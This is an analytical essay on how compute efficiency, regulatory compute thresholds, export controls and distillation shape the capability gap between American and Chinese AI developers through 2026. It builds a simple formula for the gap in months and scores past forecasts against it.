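In January 2025, most people concluded from V3 that a company with far fewer chips could now build a model that had recently needed a large American budget. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) had already named this the access effect and paired it with a performance effect, which got much less attention after V3. Both ideas come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to training data.

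Pilz and colleagues describe a model's performance p as:

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute, fₕ converts money into operations, and fₐ converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve fₕ and better methods improve fₐ. Either improvement reduces the spending needed for a fixed level of performance (the access effect) and raises the performance a fixed budget can buy (the performance effect).

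Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Chips' compute per dollar was doubling every two years, and better methods were halving the compute needed every nine months. Together, these trends imply a 160-fold drop in cost over four years, close to the actual 200-fold drop.

In an example from Pilz and colleagues, the developer with the largest budget reaches a new capability first. As costs fall, a mid-sized company reaches it too, and eventually an individual can. By then, the largest developer has moved on to something better. On this account, V3 was an ordinary case of a smaller developer reaching last year's level, and was not evidence that large budgets had stopped paying off.

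The account has exceptions. Performance on some tasks has a ceiling, so everyone else catches up with the leaders. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a bigger budget no longer improves them much. Leaders can also pull further ahead if they raise their spending faster than others or keep their best methods secret.

DeepSeek sped up the access effect by publishing its methods and releasing its models, which let others use the result without paying for any training. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in a controlled test, GLM 5.3, a downloadable Chinese model, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It derived the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Once a developer has released such a model, limits on training compute cannot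 take the capability back.

### Thresholds that stay put

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one.

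Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many tests into a single capability score. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 126, and V3 scored 137 after an update in March 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts it above the European threshold. V3 falls below the threshold despite its higher score.

V3 was not unusual in this respect. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and one of Alibaba's best 2025 models each took between 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. V4-Pro's pretraining used about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so further training with just over 3% as much compute would put it past the European threshold. American models raise the same problem at higher levels of compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 outscored xAI's Grok 4, but Epoch AI's speculative estimates are 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5, below California's threshold, and 5 × 10²⁶ for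 Grok 4, well above it.

The cause matters here. A legislator who thinks V3 escaped the threshold because DeepSeek hid compute would ask for better inspections. One who thinks it escaped because methods improve everywhere would expect the threshold to go on weakening. A capability that first takes 10²⁶ FLOP will take only 10²⁵ after:

years = ln(10) ÷ ln(yearly rate of algorithmic progress)

A tenfold efficiency gain takes 30 months at 2.5x a year, 20 months at 4x and 12 months at 10x. Because the yearly rate is uncertain, it is also uncertain how long a compute threshold will last.

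Whether this is a flaw depends on what the threshold is for. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers to meet dangerous capabilities first, so rules for those developers can address the worst risks "at least for a time". No fixed threshold can both pick out the largest developers and catch every model with a given dangerous capability for long, because the first purpose requires raising it as the largest developers' budgets grow, and the second requires lowering it, which brings in more and more small developers. The EU partly addresses this by also letting the European Commission designate models below the threshold.

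### The same gap with two explanations

A limit on a rival's chips raises a different forecasting problem, which a simple model makes clear. Let effective compute mean a company's compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. Suppose a leader's effective compute grows G-fold a year. A follower has 1/R as much compute, but borrowing from the leader, for example by distillation, multiplies what it gets from that compute by m. The follower's effective compute is then m/R of the leader's. It trails by the time the leader took to grow by a factor of R/m:

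gap in years = ln(R/m) ÷ ln(G)

A plausible value for G is 12. This is threefold yearly growth in compute, the low end for OpenAI and Anthropic, multiplied by Amodei's figure of a fourfold improvement in methods.

| | Borrowing follower | Self-reliant follower |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's compute advantage (R) | 10 | 3.3 |
| Borrowed multiplier (m) | 3 | 1 |
| Gap today | 5.8 months | 5.8 months |
| Gap after borrowing ends | 11.1 months | 5.8 months |

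An observer who sees only the six-month gap cannot tell these followers apart, and the available data fit both. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts a leading American company's advantage over a Chinese counterpart at only about 3.5 to 1. A borrowed multiplier of 3 also fits Epoch AI's rough finding that distillation can cut the compute needed severalfold, though probably not tenfold.

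If borrowing stopped, the gap would widen gradually to 11 months. The borrowing follower would still have its existing models, but it would need three times as much effective compute to match them on its own, which would take about five months at 12-fold growth. Until then it would make no progress, and the gap would widen by a month every month.

An official who thinks distillation explains why China is so close behind will expect a crackdown on it to nearly double the gap. If Chinese companies are self-reliant, the crackdown will change nothing, and the official may wrongly conclude that it was badly enforced. An official who credits only Chinese engineering will dismiss a measure that might have worked.

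Smuggled and rented chips enter the formula through R. If a self-reliant follower lost half its compute, R would rise from 3.3 to 6.6 and the gap would grow to about nine months.

### What could upset the model

The formula holds only if both companies increase their compute at the same rate, release models as soon as they finish them and devote the same share of their compute to building them. If the follower's compute doubled each year while the leader's tripled, the follower would fall another two months behind every year.

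The value of G matters as much as the explanation does. With G at 6, the follower trails by 8 months if it borrows and by 15 if it doesn't. A higher G shortens every gap because the leader passes through each level of capability more quickly. So the gap in months may shrink because progress is faster in general, even though the follower's compute disadvantage hasn't changed.

In the model, a better method also helps everyone equally. If methods help more at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the largest past gains, the leader benefits more from each one. If a tenfold advantage in compute then becomes a 16-fold advantage in effective compute, the follower trails by 13 months without borrowing, instead of 11.

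Scale matters even more when the limit applies to the leader. If a government froze the leader's compute and methods kept improving fourfold a year, G would fall from 12 to 4. But if most of that improvement came from using known methods at larger scale, the freeze would bring G much closer to 1. A forecaster who attributes such gains entirely to new methods will underestimate how much a freeze slows development. Cunningham and colleagues think scarcity encourages methods suited to small budgets, and such methods might offset part of the slowdown.

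### How the capability gap moved

Every model that topped Epoch AI's index between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with a range of four to 14 months. In the formula, a seven-month gap at 12-fold annual growth gives an R/m of about 4.3, but it doesn't determine R or m separately.

The scores for 2026 come from Bogaart and colleagues and from a reader's reply to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*.

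| Date | Leading American model | Leading Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 154 | Qwen3-Max, 145 | 9 |
| October 23, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 169 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 162 | 7 |
| November 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 174 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 162 | 12 |

The gap widened by five points in 17 days because Anthropic released a model. Epoch AI also changed how it calculates the scores around the same time, but that raised or lowered the stronger models' scores by only about one point on average, too little to explain the increase.

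According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gain of 12 points would take about ten months. But the reader who replied to Abu Baker noted that GPT-5.5 Pro had passed Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on April 23, exactly six months before the Chinese model came out and less than seven months before Fable 5.2. The two estimates differ because the top score rose unusually fast in 2026.

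Other measures spread the answers further:

- Epoch AI found that the best downloadable models, many of them Chinese, trailed closed ones by an average of four months after January 2026.
- In cybersecurity, the lag of downloadable models was six to seven months in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.
- CAISI put V4-Pro eight months behind in May.
- Stanford's annual AI Index had the best Chinese model within 2.7% of the best American one, according to Caixin Global (2026).

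A small percentage difference in test scores can hide many months of progress if models score near the test's maximum or have been trained for it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 caused this confusion in July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, shows that K3's published scores matched those of American models that were one to seven weeks old, but argues that the tests made K3 look closer than it was. Moonshot claimed rough parity, but in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, McGuire answered that claim with a joint assessment by the American and British governments.

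By the end of November, commentators were describing a wider gap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a gap of up to nine months. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, described a lead that had grown from between three and six months to nine as Washington and American companies simultaneously blocked chip smuggling, chip rental and distillation.

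That may prove to be a good forecast, but it would be another misattribution if used to explain the gap that already existed. Fable 5.2 came out on November 9 and the rule on rented chips took effect on November 19, so the rule cannot have caused the jump in the index. Earlier action against distillation and smuggling might have contributed, but a strong American release is enough to explain the jump.

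### China's compute deficit

Data show a much larger and steadier gap between the United States and China in compute than in capabilities. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one, while Parrack uses a ratio of nine to one.

In November, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examined one of China's largest AI data centers. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, calculated how much power the buildings could use, and estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales. They estimated that the site has about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power, and Cottier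 and Bye expect the Chinese site to stay far behind it until at least 2028.

These ratios probably understate how much compute China would lack without foreign chips, because many of the chips it already has are from Nvidia. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei produces about a 25th as much compute as Nvidia. If a follower's compute disadvantage rose to 25-fold and it borrowed nothing, the formula would give a gap of nearly 16 months. This is an extreme case, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and no two companies split its output and Huawei's 25 to 1.

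American policy also changes the ratio. CFR calculated that exporting three million Nvidia H200s to China in 2026 would give the country more compute than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. It expected China's shortage to get worse without those chips, because demand for compute is growing so fast.

Chinese developers use Huawei's chips mainly to run models. Huxiu's *美国AI研究员Nathan Lambert中国行* (2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, after visiting several Chinese companies in April 2026, said most teams still trained on Nvidia chips and had less room to try new designs because of the chip shortage. Unnamed sources cited in The Business Times said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centers.

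Slower releases would widen the measured gap even if Moonshot's research kept pace. If a company releases a model every six months, its latest model is three months old on average. If it releases one every 12 months, the average age is six months, which adds three months to the gap on average and more just before each release.

### Scoring the forecasts

In 2025, Amodei forecast that the gap in compute between the US and China would grow as leading developers moved toward millions of chips. The absolute gap did grow. In early 2025, DeepSeek's estimated fleet was about 175,000 H100s short of xAI's largest data center. The Chinese site in the current comparison is the equivalent of about a million H100s short of Colossus 2. The ratio of US to Chinese compute also rose from about 8 to 14, but this is weak evidence that China's relative position got worse, because the earlier Chinese figure covers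 a company's fleet and the later one covers a single site.

The capability gap did not clearly widen. Kimi K3.1 Pro was six months behind, slightly closer than Amodei had judged V3 to be. Either Chinese companies made up the difference through better methods or borrowing, or progress sped up, so that a given capability gap amounted to fewer months.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang, among others, declared the controls a failure in 2025. The strongest version of that claim, that the controls no longer mattered, now looks wrong. Moonshot expects a long delay if it loses American chips. SemiAnalysis also reported that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still ran most of its tokens on Western hardware. The milder claim, that Chinese models stayed within a year of American ones despite the controls, has been true for most of the period.

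In May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that China would probably match American capabilities that year, while the United States kept its advantage in total compute. It was right about compute but, on Epoch AI's index, wrong about capabilities, since the best Chinese models ended the year about nine points behind. Stanford's figure is closer to the prediction. The forecast is still useful because it treated capability and compute separately, whereas many reactions to V3 had taken a small capability gap as proof that compute no longer mattered.

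Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote in January 2025 that nobody should be shocked if costs fell another fivefold by the end of the year. OpenAI cut its price by 80% that summer, a fivefold drop, but whether its costs fell as much is unknown. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did.

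*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in April 2025, put the leading Chinese company about six months behind the leading American one in mid-2026. This was close to the real gap. However, the scenario attributed the gap to a shortage of compute, and the real one may have had other causes as well.

It is too early to judge Lambert's forecast. He put the American lead at about five to six months and expected it to widen to between six and nine months, or even a year, by mid-2027.

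### If American companies slow down

In September 2026, Amodei called for American companies to slow the development of their most advanced models, and the heads of several rivals backed the call. Abu Baker answered the obvious objection, that China would catch up, by saying the United States would not lose a six-month lead by pausing for about a month.

On December 1, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argued in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that today's gap is a poor guide to the one that matters, which is the gap that would exist if American companies slowed down. Today's gap reflects what Chinese companies can do while American ones are racing ahead. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which depends on domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States, which includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training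 environments, espionage and research help from American models.

The gap formula shows why the division matters. Suppose American companies froze their compute while improving their methods fourfold a year, and the follower went on growing 12-fold. A follower would draw level after:

years = ln(R) ÷ ln(12 ÷ 4)

Both followers are six months behind today. The self-reliant one, with R at 3.3, would catch up in about 13 months. The borrowing one would need about 25, because it gains less from copying as it approaches the leader and must make up the whole tenfold deficit itself. A pause would therefore look acceptable against the borrowing follower but reckless against the self-reliant one.

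Parrack also reaches a reassuring answer, but he does so by arguing that America's lead of several years in compute matters more than its lead of a few months in research. He estimates that having 3.5 times as much compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, so speed rises with roughly the square root of compute. On this estimate, an American company with that advantage could match a Chinese rival's research speed with less than a third of its own compute and use much of the rest for safety and security. Or it could use twice as much compute for research as the rival, which would make its research about 1.4 times as fast and still extend its lead.

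Parrack's argument depends on how well American models are protected. He accepts that a lead is illusory if China can steal a model's parameters or recover most of its abilities through distillation, and he counts time to improve security as one of the benefits of slowing down. He also considers that China might pool its companies' compute while American companies could not, in which case the ratio between one American company and all of China would matter more than the national ratio.

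The two arguments fit together if derived capability is large and American companies can cut it off. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because they think it plausibly has a significant influence and is comparatively easy to fix. Nobody has measured that influence well enough to say which of the model's followers Moonshot or DeepSeek more closely resembles. The restrictions of November 2026 offer a partial test, since a company that had depended heavily on borrowing should stall for several months. But the United States tightened access to rented chips while American companies were strengthening their defenses against distillation, so even a clear stall would not show how much each change contributed.
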